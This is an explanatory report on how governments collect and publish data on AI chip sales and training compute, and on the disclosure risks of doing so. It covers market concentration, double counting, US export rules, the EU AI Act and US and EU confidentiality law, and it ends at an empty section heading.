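# Confidentiality and aggregation risk in government reporting of AI compute and chip purchases

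## What governments want to know about AI chips, and what suppliers want kept secret

In government reporting of AI compute, companies tell a public authority how many AI chips they sell, buy or run, for whom and at what price, and how much computation they use to train AI models. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built to train or run these models, for example a data-center graphics processor (GPU). In November 2026 the United States introduced new reporting of this kind and Malaysia announced plans for its own. Companies treat most of this information as trade secrets. For official statistics, governments usually keep each company's answers confidential and publish only totals. This works well enough for most industries, but it works badly for AI chips because so few companies sell them that a published total can be close to one company's sales figure.

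### Chips, clusters and training compute

Developers train large models on computing clusters, which network thousands of chips to work on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the size of these clusters among the reasons governments can watch AI through its hardware. A big cluster fills a large data center and draws a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. Chips are also physical goods that officials can count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

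Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The estimate is one multiplication:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run really achieves. It is always well short of 100 percent, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100 for 16-bit arithmetic, and run them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent:

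10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The formula also works in reverse. Someone who knows the total training compute and the 100-day duration, and assumes utilization between 30 and 50 percent, can calculate that the cluster had between 8,000 and about 13,300 such chips. A developer that reveals its training compute therefore also reveals the rough size of its cluster.

Chip counts mix fast processors with slow ones, so analysts often convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks computing hardware, uses H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by the H100's. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on rated peak speeds, and real performance can differ.

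### Who knows what along the supply chain

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a foundry, most often Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures it. A server maker builds the chips into systems, commonly with 8 or 72 chips each. A cloud company installs these systems in a data center and rents out time on them, often to AI developers. Each company sees a different part of the trade.

| Party | Price | Volume | Buyer |
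|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | What each direct customer pays | Every chip it ships | The direct customer, often not the final user |
| Foundry | Its own manufacturing charge | What it makes for each designer | The designer |
| Server maker | What it charges for the finished machine, and sometimes what the chips cost | The machines it builds | Whoever ordered the machines |
| Cloud company | What it paid, and the rent it charges | Its own stock, and each customer's usage | The account holder |
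| AI developer | Its own rent or purchase price | Its own use, including training compute | Its own customers |

The foundry knows the most about how many chips are made. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's production lines to account for about 86 percent of the high-end AI chips shipped in 2027, according to figures in 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*. TSMC could therefore tell a government roughly how many of these chips are made outside China, but very little about where they went.

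Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different supply chain for Google's chips. Google designs the architecture, Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, and Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom. A form addressed to "sellers of AI chips" might therefore go to Google, Broadcom or both, and a statistician who didn't check for overlap could count the same chip twice.

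Server makers know which customer took delivery. DIGITIMES estimates that about 79 percent of high-end AI servers in 2026 go straight from contract manufacturers to their users, and the rest pass through brands such as Dell (聯合新聞網, *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵*, 2026).

Cloud companies have billing records and basic data on how their hardware is running. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this is enough to work out how much compute a customer used, and probably whether the customer was training a large model, but not what data went into the model. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the analyst Royce Tan points out that data-center operators that rent out only the building and power may have little idea who uses the chips inside. Confidentiality agreements with clients also bind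 most operators. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that suppliers may now need to know who their customers' customers are, and that their existing contracts may not entitle them to ask.

A chip supplier's sales records can miss much of the computing power that a country's companies use. Nvidia's accounts attribute 2.2 percent of revenue to Chinese customers. According to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026), a DIGITIMES analyst puts China's real contribution at 15 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-center business after adding smuggled chips, data centers that Chinese companies built abroad, and computing time that they rent remotely. Both figures could be right, because the first is based on who paid Nvidia and the second estimates who ended up with the computing power.

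### How few sellers there are

DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 15.8 million AI chips in 2026. Its 2027 forecasts, and the growth rates 聯合新聞網 reports with them, imply that four companies will ship close to 90 percent of the 2026 total, with Nvidia at about 49 percent, Google at 22, Amazon at 9 and Huawei at 8.

The market looks even more concentrated by other measures. Nvidia shipped 65.5 percent of total computing power in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped about a third as much as Nvidia, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei were far behind. Among Nvidia, AMD and Intel alone, Nvidia had 86 percent of revenue at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg data in Mreža's *Tržišni udjeli prihoda od AI-ja i podatkovnih centara*. Shares also depend heavily on how performance is measured. Nvidia's Blackwell family made up 50 percent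 of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, but 73 percent of the capacity to run AI agents, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

A statistical office that splits its world total by country will also find fewer sellers in most countries and a different dominant seller in some. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives two estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chips that reached China in 2025, 55 percent and 40 percent. For 2026, the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese designers to take nearly 90 percent of that market.

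Grouping the figures by buyer instead of seller does not protect confidentiality much better, because a few companies also do most of the buying. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

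An invented market shows why this is the root of the problem. Four suppliers, A, B, C and D, sell every AI chip in an imaginary country, and each reports its annual sales to the government:

| Supplier (invented) | Chips sold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 820,000 | 82% |
| B | 110,000 | 11% |
| C | 45,000 | 4.5% |
| D | 25,000 | 2.5% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The government publishes only the total. A reader who knows only that A is by far the largest supplier, and who takes the whole million as A's sales, gets an estimate that is 22 percent too high. That is a better estimate than outsiders have for many real chips, since most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's database span a factor of about two. B can get closer by subtracting its own 110,000 from the total, and statistical agencies have formal tests for whether a total is safe against this kind of calculation.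 If the same million chips were spread over 400 suppliers of mixed sizes, the total would be nearly useless for estimating any one supplier's sales.

### What governments would do with the figures

Export control is the most urgent use of this information in late 2026. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and wants to know whether chips sold elsewhere end up serving Chinese companies. A November 2026 rule requires some exporters to file monthly reports, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Governments of importing countries can know very little. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on December 1, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of buyers. Customs officers need names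 and details of individual shipments to enforce export controls, so totals are of little use to them.

Electricity planners care about where the chips are and how much power they draw. On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 filers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey is due to start in 2027. US energy regulators have also approved a plan for utilities to list users of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Planners can use chip counts to cross-check power figures. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a million chips rated at 1 kilowatt each would need about 2 gigawatts.

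A national electricity total from 1,400 filers is much safer to publish than a total of chip sales, though many of those sites may belong to the same few cloud companies. Companies can still object to being asked at all. The same agency began a survey of cryptocurrency miners in 2024 but stopped after two of them sued, calling it rushed and invasive, according to CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

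The useful figures for industrial planning are national capacity, prices and shortages. Sastry and colleagues note that governments already pay for domestic computing capacity and subsidize access to it. A ministry deciding how much more to buy would want to know how much the country has and what others pay. Totals and averages would mostly be enough, so published statistics serve this purpose best, but the aggregation risk shown in the invented market is also greatest here.

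To oversee the most capable models, governments need to know how much compute a handful of developers use for training. Chip sales are a poor guide to this. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, by one Epoch AI researcher's best guess. Regulators mostly rely on what developers report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues want to check those reports against cloud companies' records. In the training run worked out earlier, if the developer reported 10²⁵ FLOP but its cloud company had billed it for 10,000 chips over 100 days, the implied utilization would be under 12 percent, and an official would have good reason to ask how the remaining capacity was used.

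### Three harms of disclosure

Statisticians call it disclosure when a reader can learn one company's confidential figure, exactly or closely, from published material. Companies most readily object that a rival or a customer would learn a supplier's price or volume. Chip prices are private and vary by buyer. Epoch AI notes that analysts estimate the price of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, depending on the kind of cloud company buying it, and that Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for a rack of the newer GB300. A small cloud company that saw the lowest of these figures in an official document would ask for the same terms at its next negotiation, and a competing supplier would know what price to beat.

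Volume is nearly as sensitive, because revenue is often public and dividing it by volume gives the average price. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips outside China for $100 billion, which works out to an average of $25,000 per chip.

Published sales figures could also help suppliers coordinate on prices, at buyers' expense. Suppose that B in the invented market quietly cuts its price to win a customer from A. If the government publishes each supplier's sales every month, A soon sees B's volume rise and cuts its own price in response, so B gains little. Knowing this, B may not cut its price at all. Suppliers can keep prices high this way without an explicit agreement, as long as they see each other's moves quickly enough. Old or yearly figures are much less useful for this than recent monthly ones. It is hard to say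 whether this would happen in the real market, because chips differ so much and demand exceeds supply, but economists would look for it in a market with so few sellers.

A country's total stock of AI chips can also be sensitive, because a foreign state that knows its size and growth rate can infer something about what the country can train and run. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic as well as commercial information among the risks of governing compute. Outsiders already estimate these stocks. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* presents a breakdown that includes Chinese customers as a group. An official figure would be more precise and would confirm the estimates. In the invented market, the total of 1,000,000 would itself be the secret, so hiding A's share would not protect it.

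The distinction matters when a supplier offers to waive its secrecy. A can agree to publish its own prices, and may even welcome this if B has to publish too. But A's consent doesn't protect customers who would pay more as a result, or a government that wants to hide its capacity from an adversary.

### Files, documents and totals

Confidentiality involves several tasks that are easily confused. Suppose C, in the invented market, files a report with its 45,000 chips, its prices and the names of its customers. C is now a respondent, meaning a company that must or may report to the government. Secrecy of the raw report concerns which officials can open that file, whether a court or a rival can force its release, and whether a hacker can copy it. Redaction concerns documents that the government wants to publish, such as a decision on C's application for an export license. An official removes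 the confidential passages and numbers before publication.

An aggregate, a published figure that combines several respondents' reports, can reveal one respondent's data through arithmetic. Redaction can't prevent this, because the total of 1,000,000 contains neither A's name nor C's to black out. Even if a ministry locks up every file and redacts every document, printing that total can give away A's sales, since B can do the subtraction without seeing the files.

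## Deciding what to ask for, and from whom

What the government collects partly determines how much a published total can reveal. Officials have to decide which companies must report, what they must count, how often, and above what size. These choices affect each other. A form sent only to chip suppliers costs little to run because there are so few of them, but for the same reason almost every answer on it is a trade secret.

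### Whom to ask

Chip designers are the easiest to ask, because a handful of reports would cover nearly the whole market, but they often don't know who the final user is. Buyers know where their chips are, but there are far more buyers than designers, many are abroad, and those with smuggled chips are unlikely to report them.

In early 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed having cloud companies report on customers who train large models. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a group of technology trade associations objected that cloud companies don't readily have information about their customers' AI training. This is compatible with Heim and colleagues' argument about billing records, since a cloud company can see that 10,000 chips were busy for 100 days without knowing whether the customer trained one model or twenty. It seems fair to ask the company for the chip-hours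 but not for the model's purpose. In its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, advised the department to define a "large" model by a compute threshold and adjust the threshold over time.

Only developers know what they plan to train next, but they have an incentive to report low figures if exceeding a threshold would bring extra duties. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission's research service published, discusses how hard it is to verify declared training runs, let alone undeclared ones.

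### Counting the same chip twice

A government that asks both sellers and buyers will receive two reports of the same chip. Suppose that B, in the invented market, reports its 110,000 chips by customer, and that its larger customers report what they bought from B:

| Customer of B (invented) | B reports selling | Customer reports buying | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60,000 | 56,000 | 4,000 chips in transit at year's end |
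| Y | 30,000 | 3,750 | Y counted servers with 8 chips each |
| Z | 15,000 | 15,000 | No gap |
| Small buyers | 5,000 | No report | Too small to have to file |
| Total | 110,000 | 74,750 | |

A statistician who added up every form would get 184,750 chips, though B sold only 110,000. The solution is to total only the reports from one point in the supply chain, such as the designer's first sale. This matters more when the chain is longer. If a chip's designer, a server maker, a cloud company and a developer all report it, adding up every form counts it four times.

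The second set of reports is still useful as a check. From the totals alone, about a third of B's chips seem to be missing. By comparing the figures for each customer, an official can see that Y's figure is exactly one-eighth of B's figure for Y, which suggests a mix-up between chips and servers, and can ask X for its January delivery figures. Any gap that remains might be due to a typing error or to chips that went somewhere they shouldn't have. Malaysia has requested the US list of chip buyers to get the other half of such a comparison.

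Matching requires sellers and buyers to name each other, so the government ends up holding customer lists it would not need for a national total. It also won't catch a seller and buyer who agree on a false story, because their reports will match.

### Units, computing power, value or price

Units are the simplest to count and the easiest to check against a shipping record, but a unit count doesn't distinguish slow chips from fast ones. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. If C's 45,000 chips had a TPP of 4,000 each and D's 25,000 chips had 16,000 each, C would sell almost twice as many chips as D but less than half as much computing power.

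A ministry of finance or industry would probably prefer to ask for monetary value, because it can combine that with other economic statistics. But the value often covers more than the chip, since suppliers also sell complete servers that include memory and networking.

Officials who have both the total value and the number of units can calculate the average price, as with Huang's figures for Hopper chips, so a government that promises not to collect prices can collect only one of the two.

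An average price can still hide a discount. B might have charged one customer $15,000 per chip and another $25,000, which reports on each transaction would show but quarterly totals would not. Export control needs that much detail, but electricity planning doesn't. Agencies are tempted to collect the finer data in case they need it later, because officials can add up transactions to get a quarterly figure but can't split a quarterly figure back into transactions.

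### Where to set the threshold

A size threshold spares small companies the paperwork, and in a concentrated market it reduces accuracy only slightly. In the invented market, a threshold of 50,000 chips a year would exempt companies C and D and leave only 7 percent of sales unreported.

Dropping C and D from the survey would also let B work out A's sales exactly. The published total would be 930,000 chips from two suppliers, and B could subtract its own 110,000. If C and D stay in the survey, the same subtraction gives a figure that is too high by their combined 70,000 chips. This is a reason to ask small suppliers to report even when their chips hardly matter to policy.

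Thresholds for training compute, by contrast, are meant to catch a particular kind of activity. The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier, running at 40 percent utilization, would pass 10²³ operations in about seven hours, 10²⁵ in 29 days and 10²⁶ in 289 days. Governments have used all three as thresholds. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) recommends a threshold just above the models already in use, so that a national registry starts with the next generation and developers don't have to register existing ones.

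### The US proposal of September 2024

The most ambitious American attempt at compute reporting came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden had told the department to collect reports from developers of powerful AI models and owners of large computing clusters. The Bureau began on January 26, 2024, with a mandatory survey of developers, which its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls a pilot. In September it proposed making the reporting regular.

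Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), a US company would have had to report if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquire or build a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second

The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at the chip's speed for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 at its speed for 8-bit arithmetic, and the draft did not specify which to use. It did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which removes another ambiguity that can change a count by a factor of two.

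The two thresholds cover different companies. A developer could pass 10²⁶ operations in 100 days with about 29,000 H100s, far below the cluster threshold. A cluster at that threshold could do so in 29 days.

Reporting would have had two stages. Each quarter, a company would email the Bureau a short notice of its activities and its plans for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), security against theft, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Afterwards the company would have to file for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm it had nothing to report. The Bureau promised to keep the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law it was using to collect them.

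The rule never took effect. In November 2024, the AI policy database AGORA still listed it as a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and had repealed the executive order by January 24, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. The repeal ended the instruction to collect these reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, which gave the Bureau its power to survey companies.

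### What industry objected to

The Bureau estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total and cover at most 15 of them, which makes 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) calls this too low, because engineers, model testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast customers' demand would all have to contribute. The Chamber is probably right, but even ten times the estimate would be less than two full-time employees per company, while 100,000 chips cost $2.5 billion at the $25,000 average implied by Huang's figures. The burden argument is therefore weak for companies of this size. It would become stronger if computing got so cheap that start-ups crossed the threshold, though the Bureau said it would update its thresholds over time.

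The Chamber wanted annual reports. Two other trade groups, CCIA (2024) and SIIA (2024), would have accepted reports every six months. But a 29-day training run could begin and end between annual reports, so the government would learn about it only after the model was finished. IAPS, a think tank, wrote in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that even quarterly reports could miss a sudden breakthrough, and it wanted the Bureau to be able to request extra ones.

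The trade groups had a better case on repeated reporting, a problem that would have been easy to fix. Both CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The Bureau said in its explanation of the rule that a simple notice would be enough when nothing had changed, but the draft regulation allowed this only when a company had no reportable activity at all.

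SIIA also warned that the Bureau might collect so much that the useful parts would get lost. The draft left the questions open-ended, since they had to address the listed topics but "may not be limited to" them. Both SIIA and CCIA asked for a standard way to count compute and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Bureau has no obvious reason to refuse, because officials can't compare or add up reports if one developer counts failed and repeated runs and another doesn't.

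The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, supports collecting data on the industry, but its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* objects to all compute thresholds. It argues that some models trained with little compute could be more dangerous than larger ones, and that the government should use thresholds based on performance instead. Anthropic's later disclosure supports the first point. In December 2026 the company said it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, which means a rule with that threshold would have missed them.

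Performance thresholds can't be applied before a model exists, whereas a compute threshold can give advance notice because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use when it books the chips. SIIA's comments add that performance benchmarks are imperfect, open to gaming and likely to change. It would be sensible to use compute for advance notice, lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and test capabilities once the model exists.

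The center also worried about open-source projects, where it can be unclear who owns a model. Unclear ownership matters for questions about weights, but less for questions about compute. Such a project would need tens of thousands of chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in a few months, and the government can ask whoever runs them.

### Chip exports to China: the January 2026 rule

The Bureau took a much narrower approach in January 2026, when it began to consider exports of some advanced chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Companies supply the figures when they apply for a license and don't have to report regularly.

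Each applicant must state how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It must also show that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of that chip's US shipments. If US customers had received 1,000,000 units, the cap would be 500,000, so anyone who learned the cap could double it to get the number of US shipments.

The Bureau's explanation of the cap counts units of the product, but the regulation itself counts total TPP, from the chip's commercial launch in the United States to the date of the application. The two measures give the same limit for a single chip, because every unit has the same TPP, but they would differ if officials pooled several chips. Suppose A had sold 100,000 chips with a TPP of 5,000 and 100,000 with a TPP of 15,000 in the United States. It could then send 100,000 of the faster chips to China under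 a pooled cap on units, but only about 66,700 under a pooled cap on TPP.

Double counting could also weaken the cap. A chip designer and a server maker might both apply for licenses and cite the same US shipments. If each counted only its own exports against the cap, together they could send China as many chips as US customers had bought. To prevent this, the Bureau would have to match their applications, as described above for B and its customers.

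Applicants also have to document that exports won't delay US orders, arrange for an independent US laboratory to test the chips, and list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. The Bureau expects 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. Seventeen minutes can't be realistic if applicants take the requirements seriously. But a company that wants a license has a strong reason to do the work, so it is easier to ask for sensitive figures in a license application than in a compulsory survey.

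Enforcement may be the harder problem. In Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, the equities analyst Jay Goldberg expected the caps to be difficult to enforce, and the former White House official Saif Khan estimated that the rule would allow about two million chips into China. Actual shipments have been much smaller. A senior US official told Congress in July that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that limited deliveries reached China in August, and puts the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which must stay outside the mainland. With shipments this small, the 50 percent cap has probably not yet limited anyone.

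### Training compute under the EU AI Act

The European Union collects figures on training compute from developers but has no equivalent count of chip sales. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. According to the text of the law in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers of these models must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used for training, such as the number of operations, as well as the training time and energy consumption.

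The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when the developer expects it to, and the notice must give the estimated compute and explain how the developer calculated it (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

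The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two methods. The hardware-based one uses the formula given earlier, which starts from the number of chips. The architecture-based one counts the operations that the model's structure requires. A common approximation for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to the 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculated earlier for 10,000 chips over 100 days, so a developer could use one method to check the other. The choice of method also affects which secrets the developer gives up, because the hardware method's inputs reveal the size of its cluster, while the architecture method's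 inputs reveal the size of the model and its training data.

Most of the documentation stays with the company. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, marks who may see each item. Companies that build products on the model routinely receive the items marked for them. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, receives its items only on request, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

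These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce them and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but not these duties.

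The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Mondaq article describes two groups of requests, one about safety and security and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

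### The case for collecting less

A figure the government never collects can't leak from its computers or end up in a published table, and officials don't have to store it, check it or argue in court about who may see it. McKernon and colleagues apply this principle to their proposed registry, which would ask only for what its stated purposes require and have developers update their entries twice a year. Even this minimal registry would cover training compute, model size, training data and general information about hardware.

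Leaving out one number can make the rest much less useful. Without data on US shipments, the Bureau could not check the 50 percent cap. A ministry that sees flat sales also needs prices to tell a shortage from weak demand. If prices are rising, buyers probably want more chips than suppliers can make. If they are falling, subsidies for more computing capacity would probably be a mistake. A government that starts asking about prices in 2028 may find that companies no longer have comparable records for 2026.

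Officials can often get the answer they need from a less sensitive question. An electricity planner can ask for a site's power demand without asking what the chips cost. A ministry that wants to know roughly how large suppliers are can ask them to tick a range, such as 25,000 to 50,000 chips. A range that wide would be useless for enforcing an export cap, but an independent auditor could inspect a company's sales records and certify the ratio without giving the Bureau the underlying numbers. The Bureau would then have to trust the auditor, and it could no longer check applicants' figures against each other.

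The Model Documentation Form suggests a compromise that would suit many of these figures, in which companies must keep the records but hand them over only when an official has a specific reason to ask. This protects secrets well and preserves past figures. It works less well for national statistics, which need every company's figures on the same date, and it fails when officials don't know there is anything to ask about. A short notice that a company has crossed a threshold, like the first stage of the Bureau's 2024 proposal, would deal with much of that second problem without putting the details in a government file.

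## Promising secrecy in law

Who else can see a supplier's sales figures, and what officials can do with them, depends on the law under which the government collects them. In the invented market, C might report its 45,000 chips in a survey of the defense industry, an export license application or a statistical form, and the number would get different protection in each.

In the United States, the confidentiality provisions of the Defense Production Act cover industrial surveys, and those of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 cover export licensing. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) covers data that agencies collect only for statistics. In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act covers information that AI developers give to regulators.

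| Law | Who must keep the secret | What officials may do with the data | Who can lift the secrecy | Maximum penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Anyone | Anything short of publishing or disclosing it | The Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security | One year in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Export Control Reform Act, section 1761(h) | The government | Decide on licenses, investigate and prosecute | The Secretary of Commerce | None in the clause itself |
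| CIPSEA | Agency staff and sworn contractors | Produce statistics | Only the respondent | Five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act | Apply the Act, including through fines | No single official, though the article has exceptions | None in the article itself |

### What each law protects

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, forbids publishing or disclosing information that the President deems confidential or that a company asks the government to keep secret. Under the regulation on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* page, the Bureau deems every survey answer confidential, so C would not have to request secrecy.

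The President's power to lift the secrecy has passed to the Secretary of Commerce and from there to the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau (Federal Register, 2015). The same official therefore oversees the survey and decides whether the answers stay secret. To release them, the Under Secretary must determine that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defense. Such a finding seems unlikely for C's price list but more plausible for the country's total computing capacity, which the government might want to release to impress a rival.

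The section restricts what officials publish and disclose, but not how they use what they learn. If C's answer showed a sale to a banned customer, the Bureau could probably act on it. The Bureau assures respondents that their answers won't affect their eligibility for government funding, but the secrecy clause doesn't include that assurance.

Companies can't use confidentiality agreements with customers as a reason not to answer, since the duty to respond overrides private contracts. The Bureau also treats an answer as noncompliant if it gives totals where the Bureau wanted specifics. A company that willfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalty as an official who leaks the answer.

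Export licensing data circulates more widely within government. The secrecy clause in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* covers license applications, evidence from investigations and information that companies submit under a reporting requirement. The last category should include the monthly reports that some exporters must file under the November 2026 rule. The Secretary of Commerce may release any of this information after determining that doing so is in the national interest, a broader ground than national defense.

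Officials can use these files against the company that submitted them, and they must pass relevant information to other enforcement agencies. The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can also obtain them on request, and the full committee can publish confidential material if it decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

The clause bars only public disclosure. On its face, it would not stop the United States from giving Malaysia the list of chip buyers that its trade minister requested, as long as Malaysia kept the list secret.

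Congress was less careful to protect totals. A separate clause, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires reports to Congress on export license applications, including the names of end-users and the estimated value of the goods. It exempts those details from public disclosure, but not aggregate statistics, even if there are only two applicants in a year.

CIPSEA makes the strictest promise of secrecy. Counsel Stack's *44 U.S.C. § 3572* gives its stated purpose as ensuring that agencies use data collected under its pledge only for statistics. The U.S. Congress' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (2002) defines nonstatistical use to include any regulatory, law enforcement or judicial use that affects a particular respondent, as well as release under freedom-of-information law. No official can waive this protection, but the respondent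 can consent to disclosure. Under the U.S. Code, staff and contractors who have sworn to follow the rules commit a felony if they willfully leak the data.

CIPSEA also comes closest to dealing with aggregation. It protects data in "identifiable form", which includes any form that lets a reader reasonably infer, directly or indirectly, which respondent the data describes. *Title 13*, the Census Bureau's statute, similarly forbids publications from which a reader could identify a particular establishment's data. A total that let B work out A's sales would arguably violate both laws, even if the table named nobody. Under section 705(d), by contrast, A's lawyers would have to argue that publishing the sum of four confidential answers "discloses" one of them.

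The criminal penalties in section 705(d) and CIPSEA apply only to willful violations. A statistician who publishes an unsafe total by mistake commits no crime under either law, so the threat of prison does little to prevent accidental disclosure, which is the most likely kind in a market with four suppliers.

Even CIPSEA has exceptions. The U.S. Code lets a statistical agency give prosecutors a respondent's data when the respondent lied on the form. The Energy Information Administration's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) also records a new warning in the pledge that federal cybersecurity systems screen the data respondents send.

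Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it, a duty that none of the three American clauses contains. But the AI Office can use a developer's figures to investigate and fine that developer. The article also allows public warnings, disclosures required by criminal law, and exchanges with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements. Any punishment for a leak would have to come from EU staff rules or national law.

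### Statistics or enforcement

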